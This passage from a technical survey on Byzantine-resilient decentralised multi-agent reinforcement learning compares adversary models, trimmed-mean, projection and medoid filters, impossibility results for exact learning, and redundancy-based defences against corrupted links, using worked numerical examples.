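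LeBlanc and colleagues' model permanently divides the nodes into normal nodes and adversaries. Adversaries whose identities change over time are called mobile, as in *Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents* (2020). Suppose malware controls agent 1 and then moves to agent 2. Agent 1 follows the rules again but still holds a corrupted estimate, so the other three agents may now receive two bad values even though only one agent is adversarial at a time. A filter designed for $F=1$ can fail in this case unless agents that have just recovered also count towards the limit. If the malware eventually infects each of the five agents in turn, the honest agents' average return, $J^+$, is also no longer an average over a fixed set of agents.

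### What the adversaries know and whether they cooperate

LeBlanc and colleagues assume that the adversaries know the whole network and the other nodes' intentions, and may collude. What the adversaries can send is a separate assumption. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Asynchronous Robust Networks* (LeBlanc and Koutsoukos, 2012) considers all-knowing adversaries that may collude but must broadcast the same message to all their neighbours.

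Collusion can matter even when a filter removes every false value. Suppose seven honest agents hold the values 1 to 7, whose mean is 4, and two adversaries join them. Each agent discards the two highest and two lowest values, then averages the rest once. If one adversary sends a huge positive number and the other a huge negative one, the filter removes both, along with 1 and 7, and the mean is still 4. If both send huge positive numbers, the filter removes them along with 1 and 2, and the mean rises to 5. Two selfish agents with opposite interests might therefore do less harm than two that cooperate.

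Aldawsari and Pournaras object to models in which the adversaries know the network's structure and every agent's private objective. In their own model, each adversary has local knowledge and only limited access to the network's structure. This is often more realistic, since an attacker who compromises a thermostat is unlikely to know every household's preferences.

However, an adversary with only local knowledge can still know a lot. In the fully linked team of five, it sees the state, everyone's actions and every message, and it can sometimes work out private rewards from the messages, as in the earlier example where agent 5's reward had to be 8. In the 70-agent line, each adversary hears from only six neighbours, but if all ten adversaries share what they hear, they have information from all sixty honest agents. A modeller who assumes local knowledge should therefore explain why the adversaries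 can't share it.

The best reason to assume a worst-case adversary is that the resulting guarantee also covers unforeseen faults, as long as they affect no more than $F$ agents. But this assumption also leads to overcautious designs and makes some goals unreachable. For example, learning the exact optimum is generally impossible with Byzantine agents, so Lee and Panagou limit their attacker to a few links. A sensible compromise is to assume adversaries with full knowledge when proving a guarantee, and less capable ones when estimating the likely damage to a network.

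### Whether the adversaries' policies settle

Figura and colleagues allow the adversaries to send arbitrary messages forever, but they restrict their actions. Every adversary's policy has to converge to a fixed one:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\pi^i_t=\pi^i_*, \qquad \pi^i_{t+1}-\pi^i_t=o(\alpha_{v,t}+\alpha_{\lambda,t}).$$

Under the second condition, changes in the policy must eventually become negligible compared with the step sizes of the critic and the reward estimate.

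The proof needs this for two reasons. First, as in an honest network, the critic can converge only if the policies change more slowly than it learns, and here that includes the adversaries' policies. Second, the best policy under $J^+$ stays fixed only if the adversaries' policies do.

Suppose agent 1 blocks the corridor for 1,000 steps, stays away for 2,000, blocks it again for 4,000, and so on. The best route alternates between the ring road and the corridor forever, so the theorem doesn't apply, even though agent 1 changes its behaviour less and less often. The theorem also excludes an adversary that keeps adapting to the honest agents as fast as their critics learn. An agent that cooperates for a million steps and then switches permanently to sabotage does satisfy the assumption, which concerns only eventual behaviour. In that case, the theorem describes how the honest agents eventually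 behave, but not how much they lose while they adjust.

Figura and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries can change their policies arbitrarily. They suggest this shouldn't be an obstacle, because agents might identify an adversary by monitoring each other's policies, but they give no method for this. In their simulations, the protected agents learned near-optimal policies even though the adversaries kept changing theirs. This is a fairly weak test, because an adversary's movements can do little harm on that grid. Ye and colleagues kept the assumption three years later, and their theorem guarantees only that policies end up near a stationary point, whereas the original guaranteed a neighbourhood of a local maximum.

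### Four settings

Figura and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, Lee and Panagou, and Aldawsari and Pournaras all test their methods or attacks in simulation. None of these attacks took place on a deployed learning network, so the results don't show how often real participants deviate or how many do so at once. The choices in the table are therefore judgements about each setting rather than estimates from past incidents.

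| Setting | Identities | Number and position | Knowledge and coordination | Adversaries' policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot team with one owner | The owner issues one per robot | F-total for a small team; F-local for a large one with independent faults | Faults don't plan; a hacker may know the whole system | A broken robot's policy usually settles; a hacker's may not |
| Sensors on insecure radio links | Signed messages | A limit on corrupted links per round | The attacker hears everything within range | Not relevant if the sensors only report |
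| Learners owned by different firms | Contracts identify the firms | A small limit is hard to justify if deviating pays | Each firm knows its own data and its neighbours' messages; some may collude | Likely to keep adapting |
| Open network | Admission control, or a cost for each identity | No limit is credible without one of these | Full collusion, since one person may run many agents | Can change at any time |

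For the robot team, the main danger is a fault that all the robots share. If a software update breaks every robot, the number of adversaries jumps from zero to the whole team, and a filter designed for one or two is useless. The owner can reduce this risk by updating a few robots at a time, so that a bad update breaks no more of them than the filter can handle.

With radio sensors, the attacker's location determines which links it can corrupt. A transmitter beside one sensor may affect every link within range, so the limit on corrupted links has to be high enough for the busiest area the attacker could reach. Signatures let receivers discard most altered messages, which then count as missing, but they don't prevent jamming. If the attacker takes over a sensor and its key, the designer has to go back to modelling adversarial agents.

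Firms pose a different problem because they have similar incentives. If one firm can profit by refusing to average and steering the shared estimate, the others can gain by trying the same. There is then little reason to assume that only one in nine will deviate, even if the network can tolerate two. Audits and penalties that make deviation unprofitable would help more here than a higher $F$.

In an open network, the designer has to decide how agents are admitted before choosing a filter. If the network starts with nine fully linked agents and a filter that tolerates two adversaries, an attacker needs only three easily created identities to exceed the limit. Adding honest agents doesn't help if the attacker can add false ones just as quickly.

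## Filtering neighbours' messages, and what each filter assumes

Once a designer has set a limit of $F$ adversaries, the honest agents can use it to decide which messages to ignore. They keep the agreed local step, but in the consensus step they replace the plain average with one that a few extreme messages can't move far. The filters below differ mainly in whether they compare single parameters, predictions or whole messages.

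### The trimmed mean, step by step

The trimmed mean handles each parameter separately. For each one, an honest agent does the following:

1. It collects the values its neighbours sent.
2. It discards the $F$ highest and the $F$ lowest.
3. It averages the rest with its own value, which it always keeps.

Take the five fully linked agents again. Agent 1 is stubborn and always sends $-10$. Agents 2 to 5 have rewards of 2, 3, 6 and 8, whose mean is 4.75. They start at 0 and take a local step of size 1/2, so they send 1, 1.5, 3 and 4. With $F=1$, the first round looks like this:

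| Agent | Own value | Discards | Keeps from neighbours | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −10 and 4 | 1.5 and 3 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −10 and 4 | 1 and 3 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 3 | −10 and 4 | 1 and 1.5 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 4 | −10 and 3 | 1 and 1.5 | 2.17 |

Plain averaging would have put all four at $-0.1$, and eventually at $-10$. With the filter and the usual shrinking steps, they converge to 3.67. Agent 1 no longer controls the result when the steps are small, because its value never enters the average.

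Agent 1 still causes an error of about 1.08. The estimates converge to 3.67, the mean of 2, 3 and 6, because each time the agents discard $-10$, they also discard a high honest value, and in the long run agent 5's reward drops out of the average. If agent 1 sent 100 instead, agent 2's reward would drop out and the estimates would converge to 5.67. No other messages, even different ones for each neighbour, could move the limit below 3.67 or above 5.67. Lowering a message never raises a trimmed mean, so extremely low messages give the lowest possible limit and extremely high ones the highest.

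Sometimes an adversary's value passes the filter because it isn't extreme. It then lies between two honest values that the agent discarded or could have used instead. For example, a 5 between an honest 4 and an honest 8 has the same effect as three quarters of the 4 plus one quarter of the 8. The filtered average is therefore always a weighted average of honest values. An adversary can't bring its own reward into the estimate, but it can change how much each honest agent's reward counts, which unbalances the columns of the weight matrix.

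### Trimming Q-tables and linear critics

Xie, Mou and Sundaram applied the trimmed mean to decentralised Q-learning in 2021. Figura and colleagues report that this method gives honest agents a robust estimate of the team-average action values, and that these agents' policies converge to a neighbourhood of the best team policy.

A table suits this filter because each entry is a complete prediction for one state and one joint action, so trimming an entry compares the agents' predictions about the same thing. But even a modest error in each reward adds up over time. If the filter shifted the average reward by 1.08 in every state, as in the example above, the discounted totals with $\gamma=0.9$ would be off by $1.08/(1-0.9)=10.8$. A uniform shift wouldn't change which action looks best, but a shift that varied between actions could.

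For problems too large for a table, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, trimmed the parameters of linear critics. Their agents only estimate the value of a fixed policy, using TD(λ), in which each temporal-difference error also corrects the estimates for states visited earlier. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly it does so, and is unrelated to the reward parameters $\lambda^i$.

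Each honest agent chooses a number $q$ and discards the $q$ largest and $q$ smallest values. The theorems require $q$ to be at least the number of the agent's Byzantine neighbours and less than a third of the number of its honest ones. The network must also have enough redundancy that some agent can still reach all the others if one removes every Byzantine agent and then any $q$ further incoming links at each honest agent. The features must have bounded size, and the average squared difference between the honest agents' rewards and their mean must stay within a limit, which Wu and colleagues write as $\delta^2$.

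Under these assumptions the honest agents come to agree, and their squared disagreement shrinks at least as fast as the square of the step size. Their parameters approach those that an ordinary TD(λ) learner would find if it received every honest reward, but a gap can remain. If $v_*$ denotes that learner's parameters, the average squared distance from $v_*$ is eventually at most

$$C\left(\frac{h}{k}-1\right)\frac{\delta^2}{(1-\gamma\lambda)^2}.$$

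Here $h$ is the number of honest agents, $k$ is the smallest number of values, including its own, that any honest agent averages, and $C$ is a constant.

The factor $\delta^2$ fits the five-agent example. An adversary that can only change how much each honest reward counts has no influence if the honest rewards are all the same. When they are 2, 3, 6 and 8, their average squared difference from the mean is 5.69, so the adversary can have considerable influence by changing their weights.

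The bracket shrinks as each agent averages values from more of the honest network after trimming. If 99 honest agents and one Byzantine agent are all linked to one another and $q=1$, each honest agent averages 98 values, and the bracket is about 0.01. If one of the 99 has only ten neighbours, it averages nine values, and the bracket rises to $99/9-1=10$. A large network therefore has a small error bound only if it is also densely linked.

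Raising λ increases the bound on the error from filtering, but lowers the bound on the error a linear critic makes because its features can't represent the true values exactly. With $\gamma=0.9$, raising λ from 0 to 0.9 multiplies the factor $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$ in the first bound by about 28 and divides the factor $(1-\gamma\lambda)/(1-\gamma)$ in the second by about 5. Wu and colleagues recommend a small λ when the honest agents' rewards differ widely or the network is sparse.

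The experiments used a navigation task in which agents move towards private landmarks and lose points for collisions. One network had seven honest and two Byzantine agents, all linked to one another, with $q=2$. Other networks had nine agents, each Byzantine with probability 0.2, and each possible link was present with probability 0.7. In the main attack, Byzantine agents sent their true parameters with the signs reversed. In other attacks, they sent zeros, or another agent's parameters with random noise added. Plain averaging failed under the sign-reversing attack, while the trimmed mean kept the prediction error low. Without an attack, both rules worked well.

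These results support the method but don't directly test the theorems. In the first network, each honest agent has six honest neighbours, so $q$ would have to be less than 2, but it equals 2. The step sizes also shrink like $1/\sqrt t$, more slowly than the $1/t$ in the theorem about the error. In the five-agent network, an honest agent has three honest neighbours, so $q$ would have to be less than 1, but it equals 1. The smallest fully connected networks that meet the condition on $q$ have six agents for one adversary and ten for two, one more in each case than $(2F+1)$-robustness requires.

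Since every agent followed a fixed random policy, the experiments also can't show whether a team that trims its messages learns to act well.

### How trimming each parameter can go wrong

Trimming can mislead honest agents even when it discards everything the adversary sends. Figura and colleagues show this with a small example in their paper on resilient learning. The state $s$ is 0 or 1, each half of the time. Three honest agents, numbered 1 to 3, have the rewards $r^i=i-4s$, so their average is $2-4s$. They fit a straight line,

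$$\bar r(s)=b+ms,$$

and exchange the intercept $b$ and the slope $m$. A fourth agent is Byzantine and always sends $b=5$ and $m=-10$. In the simulation, the trimmed estimate at $s=0$ settled above 3, which is the highest reward that any honest agent receives there.

We can show why by calculating a simple case in which each agent discards the highest and lowest of all four values, even if one is its own. The honest agents then always agree after each round.

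The Byzantine intercept, 5, is always the highest, so the agents discard it along with the lowest, agent 1's. The intercept therefore follows agents 2 and 3. The Byzantine slope, $-10$, is always the lowest, so the agents discard it along with the highest, agent 3's. The slope therefore follows agents 1 and 2.

When $s=1$, agents 1 and 2 have a mean reward of $-2.5$, and the slope stops changing once $b+m=-2.5$. Agents 2 and 3 have a mean reward of $-1.5$ in that state, so the prediction is one point too low for them and they keep raising the intercept. They lower it only when $s=0$, where their mean reward is $2.5$. Because the two states are equally common, these corrections balance when the intercept is one point too high for them, at $b=3.5$, which makes the slope $-6$.

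The estimate at $s=0$ is therefore 3.5, although the honest average is 2 and the highest honest reward is 3. A prediction depends on $b+ms$, but the filter lets one group of agents correct $b$ and another correct $m$. Each parameter stays within the range of the honest messages in every round, yet the resulting line fits neither group's rewards.

The example has a weakness as evidence against trimming. Four fully linked agents form only a 2-robust network, but Figura and colleagues later require 3-robustness for one adversary. Adding a fourth honest agent with the reward $4-4s$ meets that condition. The intercept now follows agents 2, 3 and 4, and the slope follows agents 1, 2 and 3. By the same reasoning, $b=4$ and $m=-6$. The estimate at $s=0$ now equals the highest honest reward instead of exceeding it, but it is still 1.5 above the honest average of 2.5.

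The original failure returns if state 0 is slightly rarer, occurring, say, 40% of the time. The upward corrections at $s=1$ are then more frequent, and the intercept has to rise until $0.4\times(b-3)=0.6\times1$, which gives $b=4.5$. This is above all four honest rewards even though the network satisfies the robustness condition, so the problem isn't caused by having too few agents. It also gets worse for rarer states, where the team has the least experience with which to correct its predictions.

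### Comparing predictions instead of parameters

Figura and colleagues have agents compare what their neighbours' parameters predict for the situation all the agents have just observed. This works for linear estimates because all agents use the same features.

Let $f_t$ be the feature vector for the current state and joint action. An honest local step changes the reward parameters only along $f_t$, by an amount proportional to the agent's prediction error. Agent $i$ doesn't see neighbour $j$'s reward, but it can estimate that error by projecting the difference between $j$'s message and its own old parameters onto $f_t$:

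$$\epsilon^{ij}_t=\frac{f_t^\top\left(\tilde\lambda^j_t-\lambda^i_t\right)}{\alpha_{\lambda,t}\,\|f_t\|^2}.$$

If the two agents had the same parameters before the local step, then $\tilde\lambda^j_t-\lambda^i_t$ is exactly $\alpha_{\lambda,t}$ times $j$'s error times $f_t$, so $\epsilon^{ij}_t$ equals $j$'s error. If they had different parameters, $\epsilon^{ij}_t$ only approximates $j$'s error.

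Agent $i$ now has one number for each neighbour. It discards up to $F$ of the largest numbers that are above its own error, and up to $F$ of the smallest that are below it. It then takes a weighted average $\epsilon^i_t$ of the rest and repeats the local step from its old parameters with this shared error:

$$\lambda^i_{t+1}=\lambda^i_t+\alpha_{\lambda,t}\,\epsilon^i_t\,f_t.$$

The critic works the same way, with its own features and parameters.

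In the three-agent example, suppose all honest agents hold the correct line, $b=2$ and $m=-4$, and the state is 1. The feature vector is $(1,1)$, whose squared length is 2, and the step size is 0.05. The line predicts $-2$, so the honest errors are $-1$, 0 and 1. The Byzantine agent's parameters predict $-5$, so its estimated error is $(-5+2)/(0.05\times2)=-30$. Agent 2, whose own error is 0, discards $-30$ and 1 and averages $-1$ and 0 to get $-0.5$. It then lowers both parameters by $0.05\times0.5=0.025$.

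The intercept and slope now depend on the same group of agents. Rearranging the update cancels the step size and shows that agent $i$'s new prediction for the current situation is a weighted average of the predictions in the messages it kept. The method is in effect a trimmed mean of predictions, and a Byzantine agent contributes only one number to each comparison, however many parameters it sends.

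The table gives the resulting estimates at $s=0$, again letting agents discard their own values.

| Honest agents | Time spent in state 0 | Honest average | Highest honest reward | Trimming parameters | Trimming predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 50% | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 40% | 2.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 3 |

Projection reduces the error only to 0.5 in each row, because the adversary still influences which honest predictions the agents discard. The straight line here has two parameters for two states, so it can fit both trimmed averages. With fewer parameters than states, errors in one state can still affect predictions in another.

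### What projection guarantees, and how it performed

Figura and colleagues prove that the honest agents' estimates converge to a bounded common value, and their policies to a neighbourhood of a local maximum of the honest team's return. The theorem assumes at most $F$ adversaries in a $(2F+1)$-robust network, with policies that eventually settle. The required robustness doesn't grow with the number of parameters. By contrast, the paper cites a result that exact agreement on vectors requires the number of reliable agents to grow with the number of Byzantine agents times the number of parameters, and one layer of a small neural network can easily have 900 parameters.

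In the journal version by Ye and colleagues, the size of the neighbourhood depends on how far the filtered estimates are from the best linear fit to the honest average. If that distance is small, the policies end up close to a stationary point. In the worst case, they can end up anywhere in the set of policies the algorithm allows, and the theorem gives no guarantee about how well the team performs. The estimates can reach the best fit if all honest agents have the same reward, as expected from the earlier bound with $\delta^2=0$, but consensus is used precisely because the agents' rewards are private and different.

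The theorem also gives no convergence rate. Wu and colleagues give one, but for the easier problem of a fixed policy. Ye and colleagues leave a finite-time analysis of their method to future work.

The method requires little computation. In each round, an agent's work grows in proportion to its number of neighbours times the number of features, plus the number of its own actions. Agents must still send all their parameters, so the method does not reduce communication.

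Ye and colleagues tested the method by training five agents, each linked to all the others, on a ten-by-ten version of the earlier grid task for 10,000 episodes of 20 steps each. At the reported 7.9 seconds per episode, one run takes about 22 hours.

- With five honest agents, the estimated and true team returns stayed close together whether the filter discarded nothing ($F=0$) or used $F=1$. Unnecessary trimming therefore did little visible harm on this task.
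- One greedy agent again took over the team when $F=0$, and the honest agents overestimated their own return. With $F=1$, they estimated and maximised it better.
- One strategic agent tried to reduce the honest agents' return. Here Ye and colleagues compared projection with Wu and colleagues' trimmed mean, both with $F=1$. The agents that trimmed parameters overestimated the team's reward and failed to learn a good policy. Those that used projection did better on both counts.

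The last comparison is the most informative, because it shows the overestimation from the small example in a task where agents must learn to act. But it doesn't test projection alone. The agents used neural networks, whose hidden layers have no shared features to project onto, so Ye and colleagues applied the trimmed mean to each hidden parameter and used projection only in the output layer. The comparison shows that changing the filter in one layer was enough to help against this adversary. It doesn't show how well the method would work against an adversary that concentrated on the hidden layers. The convergence theorem doesn't cover those layers, because it assumes linear estimates.

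### Choosing among whole messages

Another way to keep parameters together is to treat each message as a single point and look for the centre of the group. Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues, in *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation*, use the medoid, which is the message with the smallest total distance to all the others. If agent $i$'s neighbourhood $\mathcal N_i$ includes the agent itself, it adopts

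$$v^i_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\tilde v^j_t,\; j\in\mathcal N_i}\ \sum_{p\in\mathcal N_i}\left\|\tilde v^p_t-\tilde v^j_t\right\|.$$

In the small example with three honest agents, this rule would pick agent 2's message every time and find the correct line, partly because agent 2's reward happens to equal the team average. With four honest agents, the estimate at $s=0$ would settle at 3, as it does with projection.

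Choosing one message loses much of the information in the others. When messages are single numbers and their count is odd, the medoid is the median. In the five-agent network with honest rewards of 2, 3, 6 and 8, a stubborn agent at $-10$ would bring the team to 3, and one at 100 would bring it to 6, a wider range than the trimmed mean's 3.67 to 5.67.

The soft-medoid averages all the messages but gives less weight to those far from the rest. If $D_j$ is message $j$'s total distance to the others, its weight is proportional to $e^{-D_j/T}$. A very small temperature $T$ gives the medoid, and a very large one gives the plain average. For the first-round messages $-10$, 1, 1.5, 3 and 4 with $T=10$, agent 1's message of $-10$ gets about 1% of the weight and the estimate is 2.08, compared with 1.5 for the medoid and 2.38 for the mean of the honest messages.

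Bhowmick and colleagues prove that infinitely large attacked messages can't make the aggregated parameters infinite as long as honest agents outnumber attacked ones in the neighbourhood. However, this result covers only one aggregation step, and small shifts can accumulate over many. Suppose four honest agents all hold $x$, and a Byzantine agent always sends $x-T/3$. Its weight relative to an honest message is $e^{-1}\approx0.37$, so the soft-medoid moves each honest agent down by about $0.028\,T$. The adversary can repeat this every round, so the estimates drift without limit, as in the earlier example where agent 1 added 0.1 per round. A lower temperature slows the drift but doesn't stop it. The paper's convergence proofs assume no adversary, so they don't rule out such drift.

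In the experiments, eight agents learned to control a simulated running robot and an inverted pendulum. Each worked in its own copy of the environment, so no agent's actions affected another's. They shared the parameters of both their policies and their critics. The adversary knew the whole system and trained a virtual agent to follow a harmful policy. It then altered the messages from agent 6 to pull its only neighbour, agent 0, towards the virtual agent's parameters. Bhowmick and colleagues designed one version of this attack against plain averaging and another against the median of each parameter.

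Each attack damaged the rule it was designed for. The soft-medoid earned the highest average reward with and without an attack, while the medoid's performance fell under attack. The soft-medoid's result is encouraging, but the tests included no attack designed against it. The agents also had separate environments, which makes aggregation easier than in a networked Markov decision process, where agents must combine conflicting rewards from the same events.

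A related rule, the geometric median, picks the point with the smallest total distance to all messages, whether or not that point is itself a message. For an odd count of single numbers, it is again the ordinary median, so it would give the same 3 or 6 in the five-agent network. Figura and colleagues cite evidence for it from distributed machine learning, where a central server combines the updates. They note that such methods only limit how far the result can deviate from the desired one. This is weak evidence for how the rule would perform in a consensus actor-critic, because the agents in that setting don't share an environment and can rely on a server.

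### The filters side by side

| Filter | Threat model | Network condition | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean of each parameter (Wu and colleagues) | At most $q$ Byzantine neighbours per honest agent; the policy is fixed | $q$ is below a third of each agent's honest neighbours, and one agent can still reach all others after the removals described above | Agreement, and a limit on the value error that grows with the differences between honest rewards | One sort per parameter; lost honest information; predictions can leave the honest range |
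| Projection, then trimming (Ye and colleagues) | At most $F$ Byzantine agents in the network, whose policies eventually settle | $(2F+1)$-robust | Agreement, and policies near a stationary point, though the neighbourhood may include every allowed policy | One projection per neighbour for each estimate; all agents need the same linear features |
| Medoid or soft-medoid (Bhowmick and colleagues) | Corrupted parameters from some neighbours; separate environments | More honest than attacked agents in each neighbourhood | Finite parameters after one aggregation; convergence only without an adversary | A distance for every pair of messages; the medoid uses only one message |

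## Why exact learning fails against corrupted agents but can survive corrupted links

In the five-agent example, an adversary could push the trimmed estimate as low as 3.67 or as high as 5.67, although the honest mean was 4.75. Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* that if even one agent may be Byzantine, no algorithm, whatever filter it uses, can guarantee that the honest agents learn their exact average.

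### Two worlds with the same messages

The following illustration shows why. Three agents have a reward of 2, and a fourth behaves in every round as if its reward were $-10$. There are two possibilities:

- Agent 4 is honest. Its reward counts, and the correct average is $(2+2+2-10)/4=-1$.
- Agent 4 is lying. Only the other three rewards count, and the correct average is 2.

Agents 1 to 3 receive identical messages in both worlds, so any rule they use gives the same answer in both, and that answer must be wrong in at least one. A trimmed mean of the four values discards $-10$ and one 2 and returns 2, which is right if agent 4 is lying and off by 3 if it is honest. An answer of 0.5 is off by 1.5 in either world, and no answer has a smaller worst-case error.

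More training, more links or signed messages wouldn't help, because a liar that runs the protocol on a false reward can produce the same evidence as an honest agent indefinitely. Knowing the number of liars wouldn't help either. If exactly one of the four agents is lying, it could be agent 4 or agent 1. If it's agent 1, the honest average is $(2+2-10)/3=-2$.

The same ambiguity affects decisions. Suppose these are the rewards for one action, and a second action pays everybody 0. The team should choose the second action if agent 4 is honest and the first if it is lying. Lee and Panagou cite Hairi and colleagues for the claim that agents generally can't learn optimal policies when some of them are Byzantine. The theorem only concerns evaluating a fixed policy, but this example shows how the problem also arises when choosing one.

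### What the theorem says

Hairi and colleagues consider $n$ agents, of which at most $F$ are Byzantine. The honest agents try to learn the value function for the average of their own rewards,

$$V(s)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\frac{1}{N^+}\sum_{i\in\mathcal N^+}r^i(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\right],$$

where $\mathcal N^+$ is again the set of the $N^+$ honest agents. Learning it exactly means that the expected squared distance between each honest agent's parameters and the correct ones goes to zero. Theorem 1 states that if $F>0$, no algorithm can guarantee this for every set of rewards.

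The conditions favor the honest agents. All agents are linked to one another, rewards contain no noise, every agent sees the state, and $n\ge 3F+1$. The Byzantine agents choose their actions honestly and lie only in their messages. Fewer links or noisy rewards would make the task harder.

The proof compares two worlds, one where agent 1 is Byzantine and one where agent $n$ is. In both, each agent $i$ appears to have reward $i$ and the Byzantine agent follows the algorithm, so agents 2 to $n-1$ can't tell the worlds apart. With five agents, the honest agents' average reward is 3.5 in the first world and 2.5 in the second.

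One step of the proof needs a small repair when agents use linear estimates. The two averages must lead to different parameters, but constant rewards don't always ensure this. For example, if the only feature is $+1$ in one state and $-1$ in another, and the agents spend equal time in both, the best parameter is zero for every constant reward. Giving agent $i$ a reward of $i$ times the feature repairs the proof, so the theorem still holds.

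Honest agents might settle for a weighted average $\sum_i\alpha_i r^i$ of their rewards, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Even then, by Theorem 2, no algorithm can guarantee that more than $N^+-F$ honest agents receive a positive weight.

Suppose agents 1 to 4 appear to have the rewards 1, 2, 2 and 4, and one of them may be lying. If agent 4 is lying, the honest rewards are 1, 2 and 2, and every weighted average of them lies between 1 and 2. If agent 1 is lying, the honest rewards are 2, 2 and 4, and every weighted average lies between 2 and 4. Only 2 is acceptable in both cases. But if agent 4 is lying, an answer of 2 gives no weight to agent 1, which is honest.

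In the five-agent example, the trimmed mean did as well as this limit allows. When agent 1 kept sending $-10$, the average excluded agent 5's honest reward but still included the other three. Figura and colleagues' weaker guarantee, that honest agents' estimates converge to a bounded common value, is also compatible with both theorems.

Hairi and colleagues propose a trimmed-mean algorithm, but they prove only that honest agents come to agree, and only when the critic has a single feature. The value the agents agree on may keep changing. In a navigation task with ten agents, two of them malicious, this algorithm had the best overall results against three attacks. Another rule, Krum, which picks the message closest to a group of the others, left the honest agents in close agreement but with large prediction errors. Agreement is therefore poor evidence that agents have learned the right thing.

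### Ways around the result, and what they cost

The two-worlds argument assumes that the honest agents can rely only on one another's messages, so it can fail if they have extra information about the rewards.

One source of such information is redundancy. In *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) consider agents that each have a private cost function and want to minimise the sum of the honest agents' costs. An exact solution is possible if and only if the costs are $2F$-redundant, a result from earlier work such as *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* (2020). Costs are $2F$-redundant if the total cost of any $n-F$ agents has the same minimisers as the total cost of any $n-2F$ or more of those agents.

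Suppose four sensors must locate an object on a map. Each measures a different coordinate, which places the object on a line, and no two of these lines are parallel. If one sensor reports a false line, the other three lines still meet at the object. The false line can't create a second point where three lines meet, because the lines from any two honest sensors cross only at the object, so the honest sensors can find the exact location even though they have different information.

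Private rewards rarely have this structure. The average reward is the number $x$ that minimises $\sum_i(x-r^i)^2$. With four agents and $F=1$, redundancy requires any three agents to have the same mean reward as any two of them. This happens only if all four rewards are equal, and agents with equal rewards have little need for consensus.

Noise also breaks exact redundancy. Liu and colleagues therefore define an approximate version, in which the two groups' minimisers may differ by up to $\epsilon$. They show that agents can't guarantee an error below the smallest such $\epsilon$, but can guarantee an error of at most twice that value. Agents with nearly the same objectives can therefore do nearly as well as they would if none were corrupted. For four agents with rewards of 1.9, 2, 2 and 2.1, the smallest $\epsilon$ is 0.05, so the best guaranteed error is between 0.05 and 0.1.

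Even with a trusted server, which Liu and colleagues assume in their main analysis, exact learning requires redundancy. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) gives the same necessary condition for agents without a server. A server can stop an agent from telling different neighbours different things, but it receives the same false reward as everyone else.

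Auditing the rewards would distinguish the two worlds directly. Even if an auditor checks an agent's reward in only a random 1% of rounds, an agent that lies in every round has about a 0.7% chance of going undetected for 500 rounds. Once the team excludes it, the remaining agents can learn their own average. However, somebody must be able to measure the reward independently, which is easy for a robot's distance from its target but not for a household's comfort. Audits also give up some of the privacy that the agents were protecting by exchanging estimates instead of rewards.

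### Assuming that only the links fail

Lee and Panagou avoid the impossibility result in their Q-learning paper (April 2026) and their actor-critic paper (September 2026) by assuming Byzantine edge attacks, in which every agent is honest and messages can be falsified only in transit.

This removes the ambiguity about whose reward should count. If agent 4 really sends an estimate based on a reward of $-10$, that reward is part of the team average. The receivers only need to find out what agent 4 sent. They can do this by comparing copies that arrive by different routes, as long as the attacker can't corrupt too many of those routes at once.

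The actor-critic version, FRAC-MARL, replaces the consensus step with the following procedure:

1. **Send.** After its local step, each agent sends its parameters and its identity to all its neighbours.
2. **Relay.** Each agent forwards the messages it has just received to all its neighbours.
3. **Count.** For every other agent $k$, agent $i$ collects the copies of $k$'s message, at most one from each neighbour. It accepts the most common version if at least $\tau$ copies are identical.
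4. **Average.** Agent $i$ gives each accepted message the weight $1/n$ and keeps the remaining weight for its own parameters.

In the first round of the original example with five honest agents, the agents sent 0.5, 1, 1.5, 3 and 4. Suppose an attacker changes agent 5's message to agent 1 from 4 to 100. Agent 1 receives one copy of 100 directly, but agents 2, 3 and 4 each relay a 4. With a threshold of 2, agent 1 accepts 4 and reaches the correct average, 2. Agent 1 also relays the 100 to the others, but each of them receives only one copy of it and three correct copies. A trimmed mean with $F=1$ would have discarded the 100 and a correct value, 1, leaving agent 1 with an estimate of 1.67.

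### How many routes the agents need

A route from $k$ to $i$ is either a direct link or a path through one common neighbour. Two agents therefore have as many routes between them as they have common neighbours, plus one if they are directly linked. Lee and Panagou call a network $(r,r')$-redundant, with $r>r'\ge0$, if it meets two conditions:

- If we draw a new link between every pair of agents with at least $r$ routes, the new network is connected.
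- Every other pair has at most $r'$ routes.

The actor-critic theorem requires $r>2F$, $r'=r-2F-1$ and a threshold of $\tau=r-F$. For one attack ($F=1$), choosing $r=3$ gives $r'=0$ and $\tau=2$. Any two agents must then have either no routes between them or at least three.

With three routes between two agents, one attack leaves at least two correct copies of a message, enough to reach the threshold. The attacker can create only one false copy, which is too few to be accepted. For the same reason, it can't make two agents with no routes between them accept each other's messages.

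If a pair of agents had only one or two routes between them, the attacker could make their exchange one-sided. Suppose agents $i$ and $k$ have two routes and normally accept each other's messages. If the attacker blocks one copy on its way to $k$, agent $i$ still averages in $k$'s estimate, but $k$ ignores $i$'s. The columns of the weight matrix then no longer all sum to one, so $k$'s reward counts for too much even though neither agent accepts a false value. With one route, an attacker that knows the true message could cause the same imbalance by delivering an extra copy to one agent. A trimmed mean has a similar problem, because agents choose independently which values to discard.

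The Q-learning version, FRQD-learning, needs more routes because it allows more attacks:

| | Q-learning paper | Actor-critic paper |
|---|---|---|
| What $F$ limits | Attacked links in each round of communication | Attacked transmissions across both rounds |
| Direction | An attack can corrupt messages both ways | An attack corrupts messages one way |
| False copies of one message that an agent may receive | $3F$ | $F$ |
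| Identical copies needed | $3F+1$ | $r-F$ |
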